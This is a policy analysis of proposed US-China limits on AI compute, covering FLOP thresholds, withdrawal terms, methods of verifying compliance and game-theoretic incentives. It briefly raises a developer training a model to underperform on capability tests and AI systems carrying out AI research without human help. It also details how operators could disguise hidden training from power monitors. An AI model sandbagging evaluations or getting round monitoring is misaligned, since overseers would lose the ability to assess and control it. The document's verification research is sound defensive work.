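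One possible fix is a lower threshold for models that can make good use of heavy inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and perhaps 10²⁴ for these. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests combining training and inference compute in one score. A combined score is difficult to use as a limit because training is finished before anyone uses the model, but inference compute depends on how much each user later decides to use, so the same model could be below the limit for one customer and above it for another.

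The MIRI draft would mostly not restrict inference. Inspectors would check that chips were running existing models and not training new ones, and the Technical Body could slow the connections between chips enough to prevent ordinary training but still allow inference. Scher and colleagues warn that checking what a model is being used for is much harder. A data centre legally running an old model might be answering customers' questions or running thousands of copies that search for better algorithms.

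They considered this manageable because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much. Models have become far more capable since then, and the draft would let people keep using every model trained before it took effect. If these models can do useful AI research, they could undermine the research ban without any human researcher breaking it.

A direct cap on inference would limit how many such copies could run. It would also burden ordinary people and businesses more than any other limit, because every use of AI requires inference. It would not stop a small group from using a modest number of chips for something dangerous, such as planning a cyberattack.

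### Models above a capability level

Since compute is only a stand-in for danger, governments could try to limit dangerous abilities directly. Finke's examples of models that an agreement might restrict include those that can copy themselves without help, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level, or do a large share of today's intellectual work. AI companies already have safety policies of this type. A capability limit would not weaken as algorithms improved, and it would not restrict a large but harmless model.

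The main problem with capping capabilities is testing, because governments would have to agree on a test for each capability, and a developer could train its model to do badly on that test. Finke considers this problem unsolved and for now prefers compute limits, which are easier to verify. Scher and colleagues rely mainly on FLOP limits, and use capability tests to help the Technical Body decide when to lower them.

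A limit that applies only to deployment would also come too late to stop developers from building the model and using it internally. A ban on deployment would not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a safety exercise. Someone could also steal a finished model. The earlier draft treaty tried to avoid these problems by banning the development, possession and use of models above its threshold.

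### Changing the limits and leaving

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could act only if both agreed. The council would set policy, decide whether a country had broken the agreement, and adopt amendments. Other countries could suggest amendments but could not vote on them. The council would hold a review conference every three years.

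The two vetoes protect each government from the other, but they also let either one block necessary changes. The FLOP limits have to fall as algorithms improve. The head of the Technical Body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it, so either government could keep outdated limits in place. Either could also block a finding that it had cheated or a surprise inspection of its own sites.

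The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the limits once researchers had spent years successfully solving problems of alignment (making AI reliably do what people intend) and agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build advanced AI cautiously.

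A country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", wording borrowed from arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. If there was credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence after leaving, other countries could take "protective actions", with military strikes on its data centres as a last resort.

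A government that left the agreement to build more powerful AI would have little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues recognise that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. They mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China would install switches in each other's clusters that could permanently shut them down. Each country would have to trust its rival with the power to destroy a large part of its economy's computing capacity.

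Finke recommends terms that are easier to accept. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. Finke wants members to be able to react if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. However, these terms also make it easier to prepare for a race, because developers who expected the limit to end could design their next models and sites in advance.

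### A staged start

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once, and they describe a hypothetical six-stage path. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Both countries would also begin to track chips and share limited information about them.

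Secure communication channels come next, together with confidential yearly reports on powerful AI systems and on the location and capacity of data centres. The two governments would also tell each other before very large training runs began. Negotiations on the limits start only in the third stage, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then building it safely.

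The incident channel and the talks on testing that Bessent described would fit into the first two stages. Advance notice of large training runs would be a modest addition, since neither country would have to give up any compute. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, each year spent on these early stages means that the eventual FLOP limit must start a third as high to block the same models.

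## How compliance would be checked

Neither government is likely to accept limits on its AI industry if the other could secretly ignore them. To check compliance, inspectors would have to find the chips, learn what they are doing, and make sure nobody is running an undeclared data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country trying to cheat would target the weakest part of the system. Perfect monitoring of declared data centres would achieve little if a country could easily hide another one.

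Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on technology: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Governments could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought a determined government could probably get around the technical methods until researchers had developed them much further. Researchers have since tested some of the sensors on real chips, with encouraging results, but the tests were small.

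### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could build another such factory in secret today, and they expect tracking chips from the factory to work. But in China, this would mean letting foreign inspectors into SMIC's plants.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the chips, so outsiders don't know where most of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An agreement would help by requiring owners to declare their chips. Inspectors could then compare the declarations with sales records. Smuggled chips could escape this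 check, because their buyers have already taken care to avoid leaving such records.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend focusing on chips more than on suspicious buildings. Developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so a search for one enormous data centre could miss several modest ones. Inspectors would visit each declared site, count its chips, and install cameras to check that none leave. Inspections could begin immediately because they require permission to enter but no new technology.

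Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose 1% of the chips on a country's list are not where they should be. Each randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of being in place, and the chance that 300 such chips are all in place is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors who checked 300 chips would therefore have about a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip.

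The number of checks inspectors need depends heavily on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same formula to records of what chips have done. If 0.1% of the records are false, inspectors need 3,200 checks for a 96% chance of finding one. If someone removed 10,000 H100s from the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the missing share would be 0.06%, and inspectors would need about 5,100 checks for a 95% chance of finding a missing chip, which is still manageable.

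The formula holds only if checks never miss a breach and the list is complete. If checks miss half of the breaches, inspectors need twice as many checks. Sampling from the list cannot find a chip that its owner never declared.

Chips could eventually report their own locations. Servers at known locations would send a chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. This would reveal only the chip's general location, and nobody would have to enter the building. But the chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send the replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that chips first need better protection against tampering. Scher and colleagues add that owners of existing chips could decline to install the necessary software, and their draft agreement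 relies on physical access at the start.

### Learning what the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a large language model of the time, proposed an early and influential plan for finding out.

In Shavit's plan, each chip would copy part of its memory at occasional random moments. If the chip was training a model, the copy would contain some of the model's weights. The chip would then calculate a hash of the copy, which is a short code that anyone can calculate from the data but nobody can turn back into the data. Even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. The developer would keep the copy and a full record of the training run.

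Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the stored hashes of model weights, and ask the developer which training run produced each one. They would repeat parts of that run to check that it produces those weights. To pass off an illegal run as a smaller, legal one, a developer would have to invent a legal run that produced the same weights. Shavit thinks this would probably be very difficult.

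Shavit also estimated how many inspectors the plan would need. He assumed a world with 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of catching any illegal training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000, the plan would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But by Shavit's formula, catching a run one tenth the size takes about ten times as many checks, so enforcing the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. An inspectorate of that size would be large but affordable, given that a single training run can cost $490 million.

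The plan is not ready to use. Many existing chips lack the security features it needs, and a government with unlimited access to a chip could probably defeat those features. Shavit relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage that such tampering would cause. Baker and colleagues warn that governments may have to replace insecure chips.

#### Re-running declared work

The operator of a data centre could instead declare everything its chips had done, and inspectors would re-run a random sample of the jobs. If the declared jobs are genuine and fill almost all the available chip-hours, too little time remains for a large secret run.

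Checking compliance by repeating jobs requires a computer that both governments trust to run them correctly and keep the data private. Scher and Thiergart list such a facility among the projects that governments would need to start early. Repeating a job on AI chips also does not always give exactly the same output, so inspectors would have to tolerate small differences, and an operator could exploit that tolerance.

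The operator must also be unable to rewrite its account afterwards, and Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device to ensure this. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and calculate a hash of all the data passing through. Inspectors would keep only the hashes, but could later pick some at random, demand the original data, and re-run the jobs that supposedly produced it. The device would also scrub technical details of each message, such as its exact timing, that an operator could use to hide information.

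Such a device would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, though it would not stop the training run itself. Nobody has built one yet, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

#### Measuring power

Power use is attractive as evidence because inspectors can measure it without trusting the operator. In a typical large training run, all the chips calculate and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls at the same rate. Power use during inference is much less regular. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that inspectors would struggle to rely on such signals if a government tried to disguise its training. The 2026 tests went better than this suggests, at least on a small scale.

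The easiest readings to collect are those the chips report, such as power and temperature. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used them to identify training with about 98% accuracy on nine types of chip, but detected training under the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. The operator controls the software that supplies these readings and could make it report false ones.

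A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, and recorded the chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From five seconds of data, their software could tell training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

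Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. To detect each one, they used software that had learned from the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. The detection rate for the fourth rose to at least 98% when they added a test for a brief dip in power that occurs when a chip updates the weights. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

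But inspectors can't anticipate every disguise, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, showed a detector only permitted work and had it flag everything else. On an H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of recordings that contained forbidden training, including five kinds of disguised training it had never encountered. In a day of continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

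If each chip gave a false alarm about once every nine hours, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once.

The detector's more serious weakness is that it depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. Inspectors have to make this recording on the operator's chips, and the operator may try to corrupt it. Kimpson found that if the recording was corrupted, the detector could miss hidden training without any sign that something was wrong. Inspectors can test the detector on work they know is training, but this exposes only some of the failures.

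Both experiments used one chip at a time and fairly small models. Neither tested reinforcement learning, which mixes training with inference, and Kimpson did not test an operator who keeps adjusting the disguise until it works. The company Amodo hosted the hardware for both experiments and has an obvious interest in promoting verification. It argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that verification tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other.

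Putting one meter on a whole data centre would be simpler than putting a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. They detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. Only one of the eight disguises they tried defeated their method, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a whole day they still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale trials, training with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute, so a cheat would need more chips or more time. The results are promising, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, and other machines whose power use has a similar rhythm would also trigger the alarm.

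Power readings are much worse at showing how much work the chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) concludes from measurements on A100 chips that an operator could hide computation equal to at least 41% of the declared capacity. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under strict conditions, the figure falls to about 6%. Whether 6% is acceptable depends on the cap. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, it is equivalent to 6,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about five days but would need more than six years to reach 5 × 10²⁶.

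If doubts still remain, the inspectors can insist that the operator switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the last resort that makes monitored sites manageable, because an operator can cut power to a whole data centre from one point and inspectors can easily check that it stays off. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any such enforcement, because whoever controls the switch could abuse it.

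### Detecting undeclared sites

None of these methods helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think verification is most likely to fail here, because smaller data centres show weaker signs of their presence.

A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. It would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would usually need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building would look unusual on a satellite image. One program for recognising data centres in such images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test set but missed all four smaller ones.

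A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records could help find data centres, which use power at a steady rate day and night. Utilities would have to share those records. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency sites. The records would therefore more often identify places to inspect than confirm that a site is a data centre.

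The size of the smallest site inspectors must find depends on the cap. The table again assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| H100s at a hidden site | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 4 weeks | 4 years |
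| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like a hotel's | 4 weeks | 9 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing | 9 months | 8 years | 400 years |

With a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, inspectors could concentrate on sites with well over 10,000 chips. A site with 10,000 chips would need four years to exceed the cap, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find it. With the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same site could break the agreement in three days, and a site with 1,000 chips could do it in a month. This cap, the strictest, therefore requires inspectors to find sites that satellites can't reliably recognise.

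This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not completely rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. They rely on a single public study for what satellites can detect, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

If inspectors track all new chips, they only need to look for chips hidden before the agreement began. A hidden site could not easily grow afterwards. But as algorithms improve, a site that was too small to matter at first could matter a few years later.

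#### Whistleblowers and spies

A secret data centre also needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. By the sampling formula, if a project involves 300 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is roughly 95%. With 20 people it is 18%. The real chances would depend on how carefully the government chose its staff and how severely it punished informers. Baker and colleagues therefore consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up but of uncertain value. The same applies to interviews, which work only if some participants are bad at lying.

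Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other country's permission. Governments would surely use these methods whether or not an agreement provided for them. But other countries can't easily check what an agency claims to have found. A government that learned of a hidden site from a spy might have to choose between proving its accusation and protecting the spy.

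### Inspection and secrecy

The methods that governments could use now tend to be the most intrusive. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, and an inspector who can walk around a data centre and question its staff has less need for advanced sensors. But a frontier data centre contains many things that its owner wants to keep from rivals. Someone who copied a new model's weights would get the product of an enormous training run without paying for it. Training methods and customers' data are also valuable, and armed forces do not want foreigners to know what they use AI for. Even a list of data centre locations is sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets in a war.

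*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments might verify several possible agreements, under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. Its publisher, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the ideal system as one that lets a country confirm another is following the rules while both keep their most important secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, April 2026) argues that new tools could achieve this.

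An operator can give inspectors the hash of a model without revealing the model, and can't secretly substitute another one later. But someone eventually has to examine the data behind the hash. This could happen in the jointly trusted facility, where a computer would re-run the job and show the inspectors only whether the result matched.

Both governments would then have to trust the facility's chips. Most of the best AI chips are American designs, so China might reasonably suspect a hidden flaw that leaked data or falsified results. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check chips for such flaws, which concluded that no single method is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

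Their own device would avoid the problem at the edge of the data centre. It uses optical splitters, simple components that divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. The operator could see everything that went to the inspectors and confirm that it consisted only of hashes. But the inspectors would still need the trusted facility to re-run jobs later.

Another option would let inspectors examine chips without entering the data centre. Shavit suggests that operators could send randomly selected chips to a neutral site, after removing the components that store data. This seems workable for a few hundred chips at a time, but it would not allow continuous monitoring.

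Power sensors could also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover models' designs and weights and to reconstruct users' text. A slower sensor should reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256, and the simulated building meter needed only two readings a second. Governments could probably agree on a sensor fast enough to detect training but too slow to be of much use to a spy, though they would want to test this before installing it.

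Military data centres are the hardest case, because a government might refuse to let anyone re-run military jobs, even in a sealed facility. It could ask to exempt some of its chips. According to the table above, exempting 1,000 H100s would be fairly safe with a cap of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but not with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

The MIRI draft would also allow inspectors to slow the connections between chips, which might make larger exemptions possible. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology. The arrangement is weaker against reinforcement learning, and it fits a high cap better than a low one because a single group of 128 H100s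 could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

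## Whether each side would gain by signing and complying

Inspectors could tell a government that its rival was cheating, but the rival would comply only if it expected to lose by cheating. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how quickly a breach would have to be detected, and how much the cheater would have to lose afterwards, to deter cheating.

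### Racing and restraint as a game

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build more powerful AI and restraining themselves. Each government gives every outcome a payoff, a number that is higher the more the government likes that outcome. The letters below are the standard names for these payoffs, and the numbers are made up.

| | The other side restrains itself | The other side races |
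|---|---|---|
| A government restrains itself | R = 3 | S = −5 |
| A government races | T = 5 | P = 1 |

With these payoffs, a government does better by racing whatever the other side does. If the other side holds back, the government gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other side races, the government gets 1 by racing and −5 by holding back. Both governments therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever T > R > P > S.

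R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends talking to China without signing anything. It argues that where cheating is hard to detect, an agreement restricts the country that honours it and gives an advantage to the one that doesn't. Fear of giving the other side that advantage is also the usual objection to a one-sided pause. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts would instead like something similar to nuclear arms control, with limits and checks on both countries.

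If R is above T instead, each government prefers restraint as long as the other side also holds back, but still prefers to race against a rival that is racing. In this situation, called an assurance game, each government needs to be confident that the other isn't racing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues along these lines that the two countries should talk even while they compete, because knowing more about each other's safety practices could make the race less dangerous.

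Beliefs about the danger of AI can turn one game into the other. Suppose a government thinks that any country that races has a chance q of losing control of its AI, which would leave everyone with a payoff of −20. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) − 20q, or 5 − 25q, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint if q is above 8%. A government that valued winning at 9 would prefer mutual restraint only if it put the risk above about 21%. Above roughly 29%, it would do better to hold back even if the other side raced, because its own racing would add a second chance of disaster.

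The exact percentages mean little, but they show why people who disagree about the danger also disagree about strategy. MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome, so it sees no sense in racing. In September, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. A government that really believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, even if it is wrong about the risk. An assurance game requires both governments to take the danger seriously, and each to know that the other does.

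### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, two governments that expect to deal with each other for a long time can sustain an agreement if each threatens to resume racing permanently when it catches the other cheating. Whether this works depends on how long each government expects it could cheat without being caught.

Let d be the weight a government puts on the next period relative to the present one. If d is 0.9 per quarter, a payoff one year away counts for about 66% as much as the same payoff today. The discount reflects impatience and the chance that the agreement will end for some other reason, such as a change of president.

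A government that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A government that cheats gets T for k periods, until the other side finds out, and P from then on. This is worth (T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ)/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good if

R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ,

which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The left side shrinks as detection gets slower, and the right side grows as cheating becomes more tempting. With R = 3, P = 1 and T = 5, the right side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, inspectors have six quarters to find a breach. If T rises to 9, the right side is 0.75 and they have only two quarters. The table gives the longest detection delay, in quarters, at which compliance is still worthwhile.

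| Payoff from cheating (T) | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The weight a government puts on future benefits, d, matters about as much as what it would gain by cheating. A government that expects the agreement to collapse within a year or two has a low d and will be tempted to cheat before the other side does.

Sensors on declared data centres could probably detect cheating within any of these deadlines, but an undeclared site could stay hidden for years. The level of the cap also matters, because a country that cheats gains little until it has a better model. A hidden site that could exceed MIRI's limit in days might need years to train a model as large as Grok 4.

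### If a lead is decisive

The calculation assumes that a country that cheats loses its advantage once the other side finds out and starts racing again. That may not hold, because a year of secret work might give the cheating country a permanent lead even if it were later discovered.

Let D be the cheat's payoff in every period after discovery, in place of P. The condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − D). With T = 5, R = 3 and d = 0.9, inspectors have six quarters to detect cheating if D is 1, but only two if the cheat keeps enough of its advantage to make D 2.5. If D is 3 or more, the right side is at least 1, and because dᵏ is below 1 after any delay, no inspectorate would be fast enough.

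*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that a lead could be this valuable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They think superintelligence would speed up all later military research. The country that had it might learn to locate every enemy nuclear submarine or shoot down every missile, and its rivals could then no longer deter it by threatening to retaliate. They call this a "strategic monopoly".

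The most likely route to such a monopoly is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of a few months could become enormous if a recursion made progress fast enough. If capabilities double every four months, an eight-month lead gives a country a fourfold advantage, but if they double every month, the same lead gives it a 256-fold advantage. Capability has no natural unit, so these factors are only illustrative, but they show why the length of a lead in months may be a poor guide to its importance.

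Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are less convinced that a lead in AI would be decisive. AI might improve gradually enough for the second country to stay close behind. That country could also steal the leader's model, which they think China could very probably do today. Nuclear powers could harden their forces enough to still be able to retaliate, whatever AI their rivals had.

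A country also has to put a better model to use before it gains power from it. *2028*, Anthropic's paper on export controls, treats it as dangerous for America to have only a small lead. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes an assumption behind this view, that China would beat America at applying AI in its economy and armed forces if its models were about as good.

Nobody can know whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain an overwhelming advantage until someone builds it. But an agreement's prospects depend on what governments believe. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the American research institute RAND, warn in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the expectation of such an advantage could itself drive an all-out race. A government that expects it has a reason to cheat and to suspect that its rival is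 already cheating.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the American lead in AI range from a few months to two years. In 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated about six months. Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, put it at eight months (*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*). After the September summit, Trump claimed that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people said two years (CBS News).

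The gap looks narrower on other measures. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Fudan University cites this figure from Stanford HAI. It also quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who thought in January that leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind".

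These figures measure different things. Votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of skill at hacking or AI research, where the gap could be wider. Public comparisons also leave out models that companies keep for their own use. Trump didn't explain how he arrived at his figure, and he had just told reporters that he didn't want to share the American lead. McGuire's eight months is probably a reasonable middle estimate, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

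McGuire thinks much tighter export controls could extend the US lead to 18 or 24 months. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the gaps in their controls and stopped Chinese labs from copying their models. Both figures are projections by advocates of tighter controls.

### How a lead changes the bargain

The model so far gives both countries the same payoffs, but the country that is ahead has less to fear from a race. If the United States expects P to be 2 instead of 1, because it would probably keep its lead, a return to racing is a milder punishment for cheating. With the other payoffs unchanged and d at 0.9, it will comply only if it expects China to detect cheating within three quarters instead of six. If it thinks a race is worth 3 or more, it has nothing to gain from an agreement.

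A limit that kept both countries where they are would make China permanently second. If that lowered China's payoff from mutual compliance (R) from 3 to 2, inspectors would have two quarters instead of six to catch cheating before it left China better off than complying.

The terms can affect which side benefits more. An equal ceiling on chips would require the United States to give up more, while a freeze at present levels would suit it much better. There may be terms between these two that both governments prefer to a race. Such terms would be harder to find if each government overestimated its chances in a race, because the United States would then expect to stay ahead and China would expect to catch up.

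Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that either government has a reason to sign now. It argues that the United States gains nothing from an international agreement because it can regulate its own companies whenever it likes. This argument seems incomplete, because the main thing an agreement could offer is Chinese restraint, which domestic rules would not secure. Chatham House argues more strongly that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. Power sensors and hashes might answer this objection, but they would first have to work at full scale, and Chinese officials would have to believe that they leaked nothing.

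### What the two governments say

Trump has given no sign that he wants to slow AI down. As the September summit began, he said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026, quoting Bloomberg). Two days later he ruled out "putting on brakes".

He has sounded more cautious since. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he told other leaders at the APEC summit in November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", and that "we have to be very careful" in managing them. On the same trip he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. He also repeated that he would not accept "globalist" regulation.

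These remarks are less contradictory than they sound, because Trump objects to worldwide rules and to anything that slows American companies, and a two-country arrangement against hackers or runaway agents would require neither. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American officials were already discussing such safeguards with China in September. But a limit on compute would slow American companies, and nothing Trump has said so far suggests he would accept one.

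Beijing has also dismissed calls for a slowdown. In September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing frontier AI. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

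But Amodei had combined his call with a demand for tighter controls on chip exports to China. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents the ministry's reply as an answer to that demand. Guo was asked about both the slowdown and the danger of China gaining an advantage, so his answer doesn't show how Beijing would react to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. But there is little sign of enthusiasm for one. Mint, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior people in Chinese AI companies have generally not argued for slowing down, and that the government treats AI as a source of growth and global power.

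China has endorsed the goal of keeping AI under human control but hasn't said what it would give up for it. Its internet regulator's recently updated safety framework recommends watching for AI progress that outruns people's ability to control it. Xi called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and in Shenzhen he asked Trump to help keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific mechanism for doing this.

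Chinese scholars are somewhat more hopeful about talks. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes the mood after the Beijing summit. The Fudan researchers think regular contact would be valuable precisely because conditions for comprehensive cooperation are still poor. They want to keep the rivalry from turning into a crisis. They also call chip sales the most easily verified test of each side's sincerity. Many Americans would refuse that test because they see chips as the source of the US lead.

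In another analysis, Fudan University researchers examine Anthropic's idea of a pause that would begin only if the leading labs in several countries stopped together under verification. They conclude that it would work only if both the United States and China took part. This is the logic of an assurance game, but the researchers are describing Anthropic's proposal and don't commit China to it.

### Pressure for a deal, or precautions without one

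McGuire thinks China won't accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. In his view, Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about criminals with dangerous models. He writes that the United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He adds that Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

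He therefore wants the United States to widen its lead before negotiating, by closing every loophole in its export controls. If China were far behind and falling further back, Beijing would value even modest limits on American AI. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear being caught cheating by a country with much better AI. In the model, a wider American lead lowers China's payoff from racing and makes punishment more frightening.

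This explains why China might sign, but it mostly doesn't explain why the United States would. The same lead would give the United States more to gain from racing. A president who was two years ahead might see no reason to accept any limits, and Trump has already said that a country in the lead doesn't "open it up". McGuire's plan requires a government to work hard to win a decisive advantage and then agree to restrain itself. This could happen if American leaders came to fear losing control of AI, but a bigger lead alone would not cause that fear.

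The plan also takes time. Both countries would be racing while the US lead grew, and a Chinese government that expected to fall hopelessly behind might do something more drastic than negotiate.

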